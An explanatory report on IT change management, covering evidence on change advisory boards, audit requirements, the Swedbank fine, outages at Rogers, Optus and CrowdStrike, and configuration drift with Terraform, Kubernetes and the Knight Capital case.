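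A board that never rejects a change can't prevent failures by rejection, but it may still be useful. Its secretary may send weak proposals back before the meeting, or engineers may withdraw them after a colleague asks an awkward question. The board may also approve a change on condition that it moves to another night. The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). A board in that role can approve nearly every change and still do its job, provided that it schedules them so they don't conflict. To tell whether boards were doing this or simply approving whatever they received, the FCA would have needed to know how many proposals were altered between submission and approval.

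The failure rates don't show whether boards help either, because nobody knows what the rates would have been without them. Major changes failed more often than others even though firms sent them to a board, but firms sent them there because they were risky. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change*, interpret the FCA as partly blaming weak governance for the higher rate. Participants in the FCA's workshops pointed to the complexity of the changes, and both explanations may be right.

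Emergency changes get the least review, yet they failed slightly less often than changes in general. This doesn't show that review is unnecessary, because the FCA offered two other explanations. Staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or an incident may already be open when they make the change. If a repair to a broken payment service then makes things worse, staff may record the new trouble under the old incident, and the repair won't count as a failed change.

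Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents from change. This is mild evidence that stable oversight of some kind helps, but it isn't specific to boards. Firms that keep the same arrangements for years may also have fewer incidents because they are more stable in other ways.

### Forrester's distinction

Forrester found that effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with availability, the share of time that a service works. But sending all changes to a change advisory board did not correlate with better availability, better business results or a lower change failure rate.

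The article gives no sample size or coefficients. The results probably come from a survey that Forrester ran in the last quarter of 2020 and described in *The DevOps Hypothesis Is Sound*. The respondents helped to run live systems and had influence across several teams. If they also judged whether their change management was effective, the first result may be partly circular, because people whose services rarely fail are likely to think well of their change process.

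Forrester's finding on boards concerns organisations that refer every change to them, however small. A CAB that has to approve certificate renewals and disk extensions has less time for a database upgrade, so one would expect this result even if boards were good at judging upgrades. Forrester also found that organisations adopting agile methods, which favour small and frequent releases, were more likely than others to regard their change process as essential for coordination. It advises readers to "question your CAB", but rejects the idea that DORA's research disproved change management, arguing that the research concerned whether approval should be central or local.

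### What a decisive study would compare

To test whether change advisory boards reduce failed changes, researchers would need to compare similar changes that differ only in who approves them. A large bank, for example, could choose a class of major changes that either a board or peer review with automated tests could acceptably handle, then randomly assign some of its services to each route. It could then calculate failure rates from incident logs rather than people's memories.

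The bank should assign whole services to a route before engineers write their proposals. If it randomly assigned each proposal after it arrived, every engineer would already have prepared for the board, and the trial would not measure any benefit of that preparation. The bank should also record the severity of each incident, clashes between teams, proposals that engineers amended or withdrew, and harm from waiting, such as an attack on a vulnerability that a delayed patch would have fixed.

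If 3.8 per cent of the changes under one route cause incidents, as in the FCA's sample, the bank would need about 1,200 changes in each group to detect that the other route halves this rate. This assumes an 80 per cent chance of detection and the usual 5 per cent significance level. Such a trial is feasible, since the FCA's figures imply a sample of about two dozen firms that each made roughly 2,800 major changes a year. The bank would need somewhat more than 1,200 changes per group because failures cluster in particular services. A trial of everyday changes would be much harder, since detecting a fall from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent would take about 13,500 changes in each group.

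None of the evidence described so far comes close to this design, and neither do the success stories. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023) is a conference talk about the restaurant chain Wendy's. Working with Google Cloud, the company identified its CAB as the main constraint on releasing software and streamlined its approvals. The speakers report faster releases of higher quality. But a company in the middle of a digital overhaul changes many things at once, and there was no similar group of teams that kept the board to compare against. A firm in that position could learn more with little extra effort by removing the board for half its teams six months before the other half.

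### Peer review, tests and a smaller job for the board

DORA's alternative is to check changes during development. A teammate reads the programmer's change and records an approval before it is merged into the shared code, and the deployment pipeline then tests it automatically. The pipeline can also enforce limits that no colleague can waive, such as blocking changes that would raise computing costs above a set amount. After the release, monitoring alerts the team to problems so the team can reverse the change quickly.

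The main advantage of review by a colleague is that the colleague knows the system being changed. Someone who works on the checkout page every day can spot errors that a board member from the finance department can't, such as a new line of code that will fail when a basket is empty. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A colleague can also object within the hour, while the programmer still remembers the details.

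Under this arrangement the CAB would stop approving individual changes. DORA recommends that it instead keep teams informed of one another's plans, help them improve their processes, and advise on business decisions such as whether to release early and accept more risk. DORA also recommends flagging high-risk changes early so that they get extra scrutiny. An organisation could reasonably ask the board to provide that scrutiny.

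Peer review has its own weaknesses. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA noted that manual testing and peer review are prone to human error. A colleague may share the author's assumptions, or may approve a long change after reading only part of it. Automated tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The evidence for peer review also comes largely from the same surveys as the evidence against boards, and has the same defects.

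Peer reviewers are worst at catching clashes with other teams' work, which boards ought to be best at catching. At the shoe shop, only the warehouse manager noticed that the database upgrade clashed with a delivery. A shared calendar might have shown the clash without a meeting, if the warehouse had entered the delivery. The shop could therefore leave the repair of its slow stock report to peer review and tests, and still take the database upgrade to the board.

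Neither change advisory boards nor pre-approval helps with changes that nobody in the organisation knows about. Most firms in the FCA's sample did not track their suppliers' changes. Third parties caused 18 per cent of the IT failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22 per cent of those came from changes the third parties had made, or about 4 per cent of all reported failures. HSF Kramer reports the workshops' suggestion that contracts should specify how suppliers announce their changes.

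### Do auditors and regulators require a board?

Change management rules generally require an independent approval and a record of it, but some organisations keep a CAB because they believe the rules require one.

Segregation of duties is meant to stop one person from both writing and approving a harmful change, such as code that diverts payments, so approval by a second person is enough. DORA argues that peer review meets this requirement if a system records who wrote and who approved each change, with proof of the approver's identity. The system must also prevent authors from approving their own work, and nobody should be able to change production without a record. ServiceNow also advises that organizations can meet audit requirements without a CAB by using written policies to spread approval among teams.

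Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0, they must have established procedures for changes to production systems. These procedures must include a description of the change and the reason for it, its documented effect on security, documented approval by authorised parties, security testing, and a way to deal with failures and return to a secure state. Custom software must also be tested against common attacks. The requirement doesn't mention a board, and each company decides who its authorised parties are. They can include a named colleague if the company's procedure says so.

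The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, is less specific. Its section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and those controls depend on software. If anyone could alter the program that adds up sales, the total would be unreliable. Kizirian, Leese and Heinze (2005) report that firms typically employed information system auditors to confirm that program changes followed professional standards such as COBIT, a framework for governing IT.

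Auditors look for evidence that someone independent of the programmer controlled what reached the live system. Wolters Kluwer (2024) describes a manual process in which a "change manager", one person with restricted access who had no part in the change, moves the finished code into production. If a pipeline moves the code instead, the auditor has to examine the pipeline's settings and records. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, discusses how auditors can use the output of engineering tools to judge whether newer controls work. A team that replaces its board with a pipeline should expect auditors to ask who can change the pipeline.

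### Swedbank's penalty

A regulator may also punish an organisation for bypassing a change advisory board that its own procedure requires, whether or not the law requires one. This happened to the Swedish bank Swedbank.

In April 2022 the bank had to adapt one of its most critical systems to new EU sanctions against Russia, with a report due to the authorities by 27 May. The system supported 49 important services, including online and mobile banking. Staff made the change on 28 April but set some of its parameters wrongly. The system stopped about 1.7 million deposits, and almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, many of them just after payday. About 160,000 couldn't make payments. While correcting the fault, the bank delayed another 2.1 million payments and credited some cash deposits twice. It fixed the last technical errors on 4 May.

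*Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, lists the steps that bank staff skipped. They filed no formal change request, assessed no risks and prepared no recovery plan. They also did not tell the system's supplier, which had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change. The change needed approval from the CAB because it fell outside the bank's usual service window, but the board never saw it. Under the bank's rules, the board would have considered how a failure would affect online and mobile banking, and whether the date was too close to salary payments.

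The regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, or nearly 82 million US dollars (Reuters, *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control*, 2023). Swedbank had argued that its procedures were adequate and normally worked well. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures are not enough without controls that detect when staff ignore them, and none of the bank's controls had detected this change. The regulator treated the violation as a single event, which helped keep the fine far below the 7.1 billion kronor maximum.

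Kosli objects that the regulator's reasoning is circular, because it punished the bank for breaking a promise to follow a process without asking whether the process reduces risk. The objection is fair with respect to the CAB. Finansinspektionen did not establish that the board would have spotted a wrong parameter, and a colleague checking the settings or a test on a copy of the system would have been more likely to catch it. The board would more likely have helped by moving the change away from payday. The objection is weaker for the missing recovery plan, since Swedbank itself thought that skipping the procedure had probably slowed its diagnosis and made the damage worse.

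After the incident, the bank began building a function into the system to enforce the procedure and introduced compulsory yearly training. The decision does not prevent a bank from sending fewer changes to its board, but the bank would have to rewrite its procedure before staff stopped following the old one, and have a way to notice when staff ignored the new one.

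## Does a run of successful changes show that the next one is safe?

Organisations usually decide which changes can go ahead without the board by looking at how similar changes went before. The University of Texas at Austin wants three successes before it pre-approves a procedure, and EGI accepts one. A short run of successes is weak evidence that a procedure rarely fails. It is no evidence about a step that the earlier changes didn't include, and such a step caused each of the large outages at Rogers, Optus and CrowdStrike.

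### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that every use of a procedure has the same chance of failing, p, and that the result of one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that n uses all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A procedure that fails one time in ten has a 21 per cent chance of succeeding fifteen times in a row, so fifteen successes don't rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent.

By convention, statisticians rule out only those rates that would have made the clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

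p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (EGI's minimum) | 95 per cent |
| 3 (the Texas rule) | 63 per cent |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 15 | 18 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 186 | 1.6 per cent, the average in the FCA's sample of financial firms |
| 299 | Just under 1 per cent |

For longer runs, dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same answer. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, a team needs 299 uses if none has failed, or 473 in all if one has.

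The upper limit of 18 per cent is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after fifteen successes. The true rate is probably far lower, because most changes of any kind succeed.

Even this modest conclusion assumes that the uses involved the same kind of change, were made under the same conditions, and were independent of one another. Successes on identical servers in one afternoon are not independent, because whatever made the change work on the first server probably made it work on the others. Fifteen successes in quiet months are also weak evidence that the change will be safe in the week before Christmas.

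The calculation also leaves out severity. If a procedure fails once in 200 uses and a team uses it 1,000 times a year, the team should expect about five failures a year. That may be acceptable for certificate renewals on a test website, but for the central routers of a national telephone network it would mean five national emergencies. The count of successes is the same in both cases, so the team has to work out the possible damage from the systems the change affects.

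### Rogers, July 2022

In the summer of 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers was upgrading, in seven phases, the single core network that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, reports that Rogers rated the risk of the initial change as "High" and the ones after it as "Medium". By the sixth phase, an algorithm that gave weight to earlier successes had lowered the rating to "Low".

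The rating determined how much checking the work received. Because the sixth phase was rated "Low", staff did not have to test it in a laboratory, seek approval from more senior people or give it any extra scrutiny.

In that phase, at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. The filter limited which internet routes these routers passed to the core, and staff removed it to tidy up the configuration. The distribution routers then sent the core far more routing information than it could process. Rogers had not limited how much the core routers would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing capacity and began crashing within two minutes.

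More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach 9-1-1. The outage also disrupted electronic payments across the country. Rogers restored service gradually over about 26 hours.

Finding the cause took about 14 of those hours. Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the failed core, and many of their phones depended on that core too. They had also made several changes in the same maintenance window. One had closed as "Completed – No Issues" before the one that caused the failure began. The engineers suspected both, so they had trouble deciding which to undo.

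Even if the five completed phases had all repeated the same operation, they would have been weak evidence, because five successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. But none of them had tested what would happen without the filter. Xona Partners judge that a change to how routes pass into the core should have been rated high risk and tested in a laboratory, however the earlier phases had gone.

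Under success-weighted scoring, a change's risk rating falls with every success, so it is at its lowest just before the first failure. This matters more when the rating also determines how closely a change is checked. At Rogers, the low rating removed checks that might have prevented the failure.

Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Under the new method, deleting the filter would have been a "restricted" change with a high rating, which brings stricter audits and approvals. Laboratory testing is one factor that can lower a rating. This is a clear improvement, because a test of the actual change is better evidence than the success of different work. However, a formula written after an accident would be expected to give that accident a high score. Xona Partners say that such a complex algorithm can be judged only in use, and that a live network is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

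### Optus, September 2025

The Australian telecoms company Optus had a longer record, and its changes were apparently much more alike. It planned to have engineers from its contractor Nokia upgrade the software on eighteen firewalls, and the first fifteen upgrades went well. The sixteenth, on 18 September 2025, blocked calls to Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number, from several states and territories for almost 14 hours. Of 605 attempted calls, 455 failed. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage was linked to two deaths.

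Optus's board commissioned a review from the executive Kerry Schott and published it in December 2025. TelSoc's *News and Events* describes her findings in detail, reproducing coverage from the trade newsletter CommsDay.

The sixteenth firewall was an Internet Exchange (IX) type, which engineers normally upgrade without isolating it from traffic. They had upgraded six others that way in the same programme, most recently on 4 September. This time an Optus engineer chose isolation "to err on the side of caution", which is safe only if somebody diverts the traffic first. The change request included an instruction for Nokia to lock the gateway, a control point on the route of emergency calls, but no clear instruction to divert the calls.

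Nokia then chose a written procedure from 2022 that didn't automatically include a diversion, although engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange only weeks before. Three peer reviews missed the mistake. When Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight, ordinary calls soon went through by other routes, but most emergency calls did not.

Nokia had labelled the change both "urgent" and "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review. The senior change advisory board did not examine it either, because the firewall wasn't flagged as high risk. It is unclear whether the fifteen earlier successes led to the "no impact" label. The label would have suited the six earlier IX upgrades, but not this one, which involved locking a gateway.

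The timetable also differed. *Optus report whitewashes Australia's emergency phone breakdowns* (2025), from WSWS, a socialist news site hostile to the company, quotes Schott's observation that the team had done every other upgrade in the programme in one night. Doing the work in one night would have kept the gateway locked for at most six hours. The team spread this upgrade over two nights and planned to leave the gateway locked for 24 hours or more.

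Staff also had several chances to stop the outage early. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's engineers attributed the first to the planned work. When another followed, Optus asked whether the upgrade was responsible but did not investigate further. After fifteen successful upgrades, a false alarm may have seemed the most likely explanation. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, but nobody noticed. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. Five customers told the call centre that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but it did not pass their reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it, at 1:31 p.m.

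The Australian regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), then directed Optus to supply information about how it tests for outages before changing its systems, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). In July 2026 it took Optus Mobile to court. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and failing to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is 250,000 Australian dollars per contravention, so the total could reach about 251 million dollars if the court counts 1,005 contraventions. The allegations are unproven and concern the calls themselves, so a ruling may not explain why Optus and Nokia misjudged the change.

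### Was carelessness the cause?

Schott put the mistakes down to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor adherence to procedure. She also describes "a focus on speed and getting the task done" in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Ten Mistakes Marred Firewall Upgrade At Australian Telco, Contributing To Two Deaths*. Optus's leaders have largely agreed. Information Age reports that its chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators that the initial mistake, choosing the wrong plan for a routine upgrade, was "a human error". The chairman, John Arthur, said the company had controls but staff did not follow them, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026).

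Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, rejects this explanation in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. The review lists ten mistakes, but Hochstein complains that it barely examines why they made sense to the people involved. For example, somebody had a reason for classifying the change as having no impact, and unless Optus knows that reason, it can't tell whether the next engineer will do the same. Hochstein also argues that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow the process. The review lists locking the gateway as a mistake, although the engineer who did it was correctly following a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed.

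Hochstein's claim about all ten goes too far, because staff missed planning meetings and left alerts uninvestigated, and both look like departures from the expected process. The review also explains more than the criticism suggests. According to TelSoc, Schott found poor morale in the offshore operation, thought it might discourage staff from challenging errors, and suggested a more cooperative relationship with Nokia.

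Hochstein is right, however, about the decisions that made this upgrade different from the earlier ones. The review says that Nokia selected the 2022 procedure "for reasons that are unclear", and it doesn't explain the two-night timetable either. It records why the engineer isolated the firewall, but not why the same doubt had not arisen in six previous upgrades. An organisation would need these missing facts to know when its record of success no longer applies.

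The disagreement affects what Optus should do next. If carelessness was the cause, supervision and penalties might help. Arthur promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases", according to Information Age. But if the engineers had several similar procedures to choose from and no easy way to tell them apart, a careful replacement could make the same choice. Either way, withdrawing the 2022 procedure would help, unless it still had a proper use. Penalties, like North Dakota's rule against deviating from a plan, may also discourage staff from recording small faults, which would inflate the record of success.

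### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent "Rapid Response Content", data files that define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, to every customer at once so that the software could respond quickly to new methods of attack.

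In February 2024 the company had introduced a new type of this content to detect attacks that misuse one of the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released the first item that day and three more in April, all without trouble. In its preliminary review, published five days after the outage, the company said it had released the July content because of the March test, its trust in an automated checker, and the earlier successful releases.

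In a fuller analysis published that August, the company explained why those successes were misleading. The new type of content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In all four earlier items, the last field held a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the July items required a specific match in that field. The program tried to read a twenty-first value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. The automated checker had let the item through because it too expected 21 values.

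The flaw had therefore been present since February, and the earlier releases had succeeded without triggering it. Although those releases ran on millions of computers, every computer received the same content, and running one item with a wildcard on a million computers is still only one trial of what a new item might do. CrowdStrike so far had four successes, for which the upper limit is 53 per cent, rather than the 299 needed for a limit of 1 per cent.

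### What was new each time

| | What had succeeded | What was new | Earlier successes that had tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Five phases of one upgrade | Deleting a routing filter | None |
| Optus | Fifteen firewall upgrades, six of them on the same type | Locking the gateway without diverting calls | None |
| CrowdStrike | Four items of one type of content | A specific match in the last field | None |

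The organisations had different chances of noticing that the new change was unlike the earlier ones. Rogers made the mistake of treating all the phases of its project as one track record. The new step was visible in the change request, and a reviewer who read it without knowing the rating could have seen that deleting a filter had little in common with the earlier phases.

The job at Optus had the same name as before, so noticing the difference meant comparing the request with the previous IX upgrade. A program could have done this by checking which procedure each request cited and whether it involved locking a gateway. Both checks would have flagged this request.

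This kind of comparison would not have helped CrowdStrike much. Every new item differs from the previous one by design, and nobody at the company knew that a wildcard in the last field was hiding a flaw. The company could have found the flaw by testing each field with a specific value, or limited the damage by releasing the item to a few computers first.

### Why use past success at all?

These three outages are a biased sample, because people investigate the low risk ratings that precede disasters but not the many that precede successful changes. The outages show how success-weighted scoring can go wrong, but not how often it does. An organisation could find out from its own records by comparing the failure rate of changes whose ratings fell because of earlier successes with that of changes rated low for other reasons.

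Reviewers also can't ignore history altogether. An experienced reviewer who calls a disk extension safe is relying on past disk extensions, only less systematically. If past success never counted, even certificate renewals would always need individual approval.

The upper limit also leaves out most of what engineers know. They trust a certificate renewal partly because they understand each step and can restore the old file, and they would be right to trust it after far fewer than 299 successes. They can also draw on how other changes have gone. Suppose a team starts from the FCA's average failure rate of 1.6 per cent and gives it the weight of 62 earlier changes, one of which failed. Fifteen successes of its own would lower the estimate only to 1 in 77, or 1.3 per cent, so most of the team's confidence would still come from what it knew before the run began.

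Counting past successes works best for frequent changes, which are the ones organisations most want to pre-approve. A team that renews certificates every working day can reach 299 successes in little more than a year, but a team that upgrades its core network every five years never will. For rare changes, the record is of little use except as a warning when something has gone wrong.

### When an earlier success should count

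An earlier successful change should lower the risk rating of a new one only if it used the same version of the procedure on the same kind of component and tested the same parts of the system. Somebody must also have checked afterwards for the kind of failure that matters. If Optus had checked only ordinary calls, it would have recorded its sixteenth upgrade as a success.

When a step fails these conditions, its count of successes goes back to zero. This applies even to a precaution, such as the decision to isolate the firewall, and to a new version of the tool or AI model that does the work. The rest of the procedure can keep its record, but the new step needs its own test or review.

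No two changes are identical, and it is hard to decide which differences matter. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Optus could have counted all fifteen firewall upgrades, which gives an upper limit of 18 per cent, or only the six on IX firewalls, which gives 39 per cent. It could also have counted only upgrades in which engineers locked the gateway without diverting calls, but the programme had none, so there would have been no data for the formula. An engineer can't choose between these classes by arithmetic, and has to ask how the change could fail and which earlier changes would have failed in the same way.

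Past success should also affect only the estimated likelihood of failure. The damage a failure could do depends on what the change touches, no matter how often the change has succeeded. An organisation should therefore rate likelihood and damage separately, and require a test or a second opinion whenever the damage could be severe. Virginia Tech's questionnaire, in which one answer of "high" rules out pre-approval, comes close to this.

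None of this helps with a difference that nobody knows about, like the one at CrowdStrike, so changes that go to many machines should also go out in stages. Staging gives the team evidence about the change it is making. A fault that crashes every machine will appear on the first one. If a fault crashes only 1 in 100, a first batch of 299 machines chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, by the same arithmetic as before. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this type of content after the outage. Staging is less useful for a change like the one at Rogers, where altering a few routers could bring down the network they all shared.

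Finally, the rest of the system has to be the same as it was when the earlier changes succeeded, and an engineer may not be able to tell whether it is by comparing two procedures. At Optus, a timer controlled how long an emergency call kept trying to connect before the phone looked for another way through. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because one model of phone was failing to reconnect after unsuccessful emergency calls. TelSoc reports that the short setting appears to have made it harder for callers to reach another network once the gateway was locked. The timer was not part of any firewall procedure, so even a careful comparison with the previous fifteen upgrades would have missed it.

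## What is configuration drift, and how is it found and corrected?

Configuration drift is a difference between a system's approved or declared configuration and its actual one. Production systems often change without anyone updating the record. Teams find drift by comparing the two configurations, and they correct it by changing either the system or the record.

### Approved, declared and running

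A system's approved configuration is the one the change authority agreed to. Its declared configuration is the description in the organisation's records, and its running configuration is how the machines currently behave. Many teams now keep the declared configuration as code, a practice called infrastructure as code. They write files that list the servers, networks and permissions they want, and a tool such as Terraform creates them.

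Suppose the shoe shop compares all three on the Wednesday after its emergency, a day before the patch for the reviews feature arrives.

| Setting | Approved | Declared in code | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Off until the patch is in place | On | Off |
| Who may connect to the database | The shop's own servers | The shop's own servers | Any computer on the internet |
| How long the shop keeps its access logs | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
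| Number of checkout servers | 4 to 10, depending on traffic | 4 to 10 | 7 |

The reviews setting is right on the live site and wrong in the code, so the team should update the code. The database setting is right in the code and wrong on the live site, so the team should restore the live setting at once. Somebody edited the code without approval and shortened the time that access logs are kept. The number of checkout servers is within its allowed range and needs no action.

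Most drift tools compare only the declared and running states. Such a tool would flag the first two settings but could not determine which state was correct, and it would miss the access logs because their declared and running states match.

### How the gaps open

Drift often begins with a sensible shortcut. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider to explain why engineers bypass their own code. During an incident, a direct command is faster than editing a file and deploying it. When tuning performance, engineers may try a dozen values in a dashboard and never copy the best one back into the code. When diagnosing a fault, they turn on extra logging and forget to turn it off.

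A gap can also exist from the start. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bug in the deployment tool or the cloud provider's software can create a server without its proper firewall rules and report no error. Deployments that stop halfway similarly leave some machines on the new version and others on the old.

A vendor update can cause a failure even if nobody changes the configuration. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) gives the example of an outage at Reddit, which used Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines. One value in Reddit's configuration contained the word "master", which became obsolete with Kubernetes version 1.24. Comparing that value with an older copy would not have revealed the problem, because only the software had changed.

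### Baselines and the NIST controls

To measure drift, a team needs a fixed reference point, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a baseline. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128; Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) defines a baseline as a set of specifications formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, which can be changed only through change control. It may cover software versions, patches, security settings and how components connect.

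NIST's catalogue of security controls for US agencies, SP 800-53, turns this into requirements. Control CM-2 requires a current, documented baseline. CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, covers changes to that baseline. The organisation must decide which types of change to control, review each proposal for its effects on security and privacy, record the decision and monitor what follows. An optional addition, CM-3(7), requires the organisation to review past changes to the system to determine whether any were unauthorised. CSF Tools does not list CM-3(7) in the standard set for any impact level, so an agency can control every proposed change without regularly searching for unauthorised ones.

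NIST leaves the intervals to each organisation. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires a baseline review once a year and the CM-3(7) search twice a year. It also requires staff to keep change records for at least six months. An office that met only these minimums could have deleted its records of changes from the first half of the year by the time it reviewed the baseline.

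Johnson and colleagues observe in SP 800-128 that a new baseline implies that someone has approved every change since the previous one. If the shoe shop copied its live settings on Wednesday and signed them off as a new baseline, it would appear to have approved opening its database to the internet. A team should therefore account for each difference before signing off a new baseline.

SP 800-128 also has its own version of the standard change. It lets organisations pre-approve some types of change, which then skip the board, and exempt others from change control altogether. Its examples of pre-approved changes are vendors' security patches, new antivirus signatures and replacements for broken hardware. Staff must still test and document these, and may have to update the baseline afterwards. Its examples of exempt changes are edits to a database's contents, changes to users' files, and the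 creation or removal of accounts. Exempting accounts is questionable, because a new account with administrator rights affects who can make all the other changes. An organisation that does so needs another way to detect new administrator accounts.

### A comparison in Terraform

A drift check compares the declared state with the running state and classifies each difference. A person or a program then restores the declared setting or records the new one.

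Terraform complicates the first step because it uses two records. Engineers write configuration files that describe what they want, and Terraform writes a state file that lists the things it manages and the settings it last recorded for them. *Manage resource drift*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, shows how the two can come to differ. In its example, a server's firewall group admits administrators through port 22. An engineer then bypasses Terraform and swaps this group for one that admits web traffic through port 8080 and locks the administrators out.

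| Stage | Configuration file | State file | Running server |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first deployment | Port 22 | Port 22 | Port 22 |
| After the manual swap | Port 22 | Port 22 | Port 8080 |
| After a "refresh-only" run | Port 22 | Port 8080 | Port 8080 |
| After editing the file and running Terraform normally | Both | Both | Both |

A refresh-only run displays the difference, marking the new group with a plus sign and the missing one with a minus. If the engineer accepts it, Terraform updates the state file but doesn't change the server or the configuration file. The drift remains, so a normal run would try to undo the manual swap. In the tutorial, the engineer wants both ports open, so neither the old setting nor the new one is right. They add the second group to the configuration file, bring it under Terraform's management, and then run Terraform normally.

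HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* describes the usual choice as accepting the new value or reapplying the old one. Terraform can't make that choice because it has no record of what anyone approved. Johnson and colleagues suggest deciding by asking who made the change, whether it happened during a scheduled maintenance window, and whether it matches an approved request. A change with no matching request may still be useful, but someone should assess it before adding it to the code.

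Large systems produce more differences than people can examine this way. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a program that sorts these differences into four levels of severity. It rates changes to access rules as critical, for example, and changes to descriptive labels as low. It can also ignore expected differences, such as the number of servers in a group that grows and shrinks with traffic.

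In a test on Amazon's cloud, Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 differences, eight of which affected security. Showing only those that tfdrift rated in its two highest levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The article gives this as 94 per cent, but seven out of eight is 87.5 per cent. The missed change, which tfdrift rated medium, was to the version of the software that runs a program. Eight security changes are too few to estimate how many tfdrift would miss in normal use, so a team would be wise to check the lower levels occasionally.

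### Continuous correction in Kubernetes

Terraform compares the desired and actual states when a person or a scheduled job runs it. Kubernetes compares them continuously. If the shop has configured it to run three copies of the checkout program and one crashes, Kubernetes detects that only two are running and starts another.

GitOps adds a second loop. The team keeps the declared configuration in Git, which records every edit and its author, and a GitOps tool compares those files with the settings stored in Kubernetes. An engineer might use a direct command during a sale to raise the number of copies from three to six. Kubernetes starts three more and finds no drift, because its own stored setting is now six. The GitOps tool does find drift, because the number in Git is still three. If the team has turned on automatic correction, the tool restores the setting to three, and Kubernetes shuts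 down half of the copies during the sale. To keep all six, the engineer has to change the file in Git.

A program can fail even when its settings match the intended ones, so *Performance Evaluation of Intent-Based Networking Scenarios* (2025), a benchmark of GitOps tools, measures the time a program takes to deploy separately from the time it takes to become healthy. A team that checks only for drift could find none while customers are getting an error page.

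### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars because one of its eight order-routing servers differed from the other seven. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation.

The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg after the move.

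In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the on-off marker, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg in each order. From 27 July, technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time, but one of them missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing the code in stages didn't expose the mistake either, because the flagged orders began only when the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

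That morning, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

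Knight's engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven good servers. This activated Power Peg on those as well, so the servers now matched but all had the wrong code.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the losses, and a program comparing the files on all eight servers would have found the one that differed before trading began. However, a drift check would have caught only the last of Knight's mistakes, because until late July all eight servers carried the same defective function and a comparison would have found no difference. Knight paid a $12 million fine and settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

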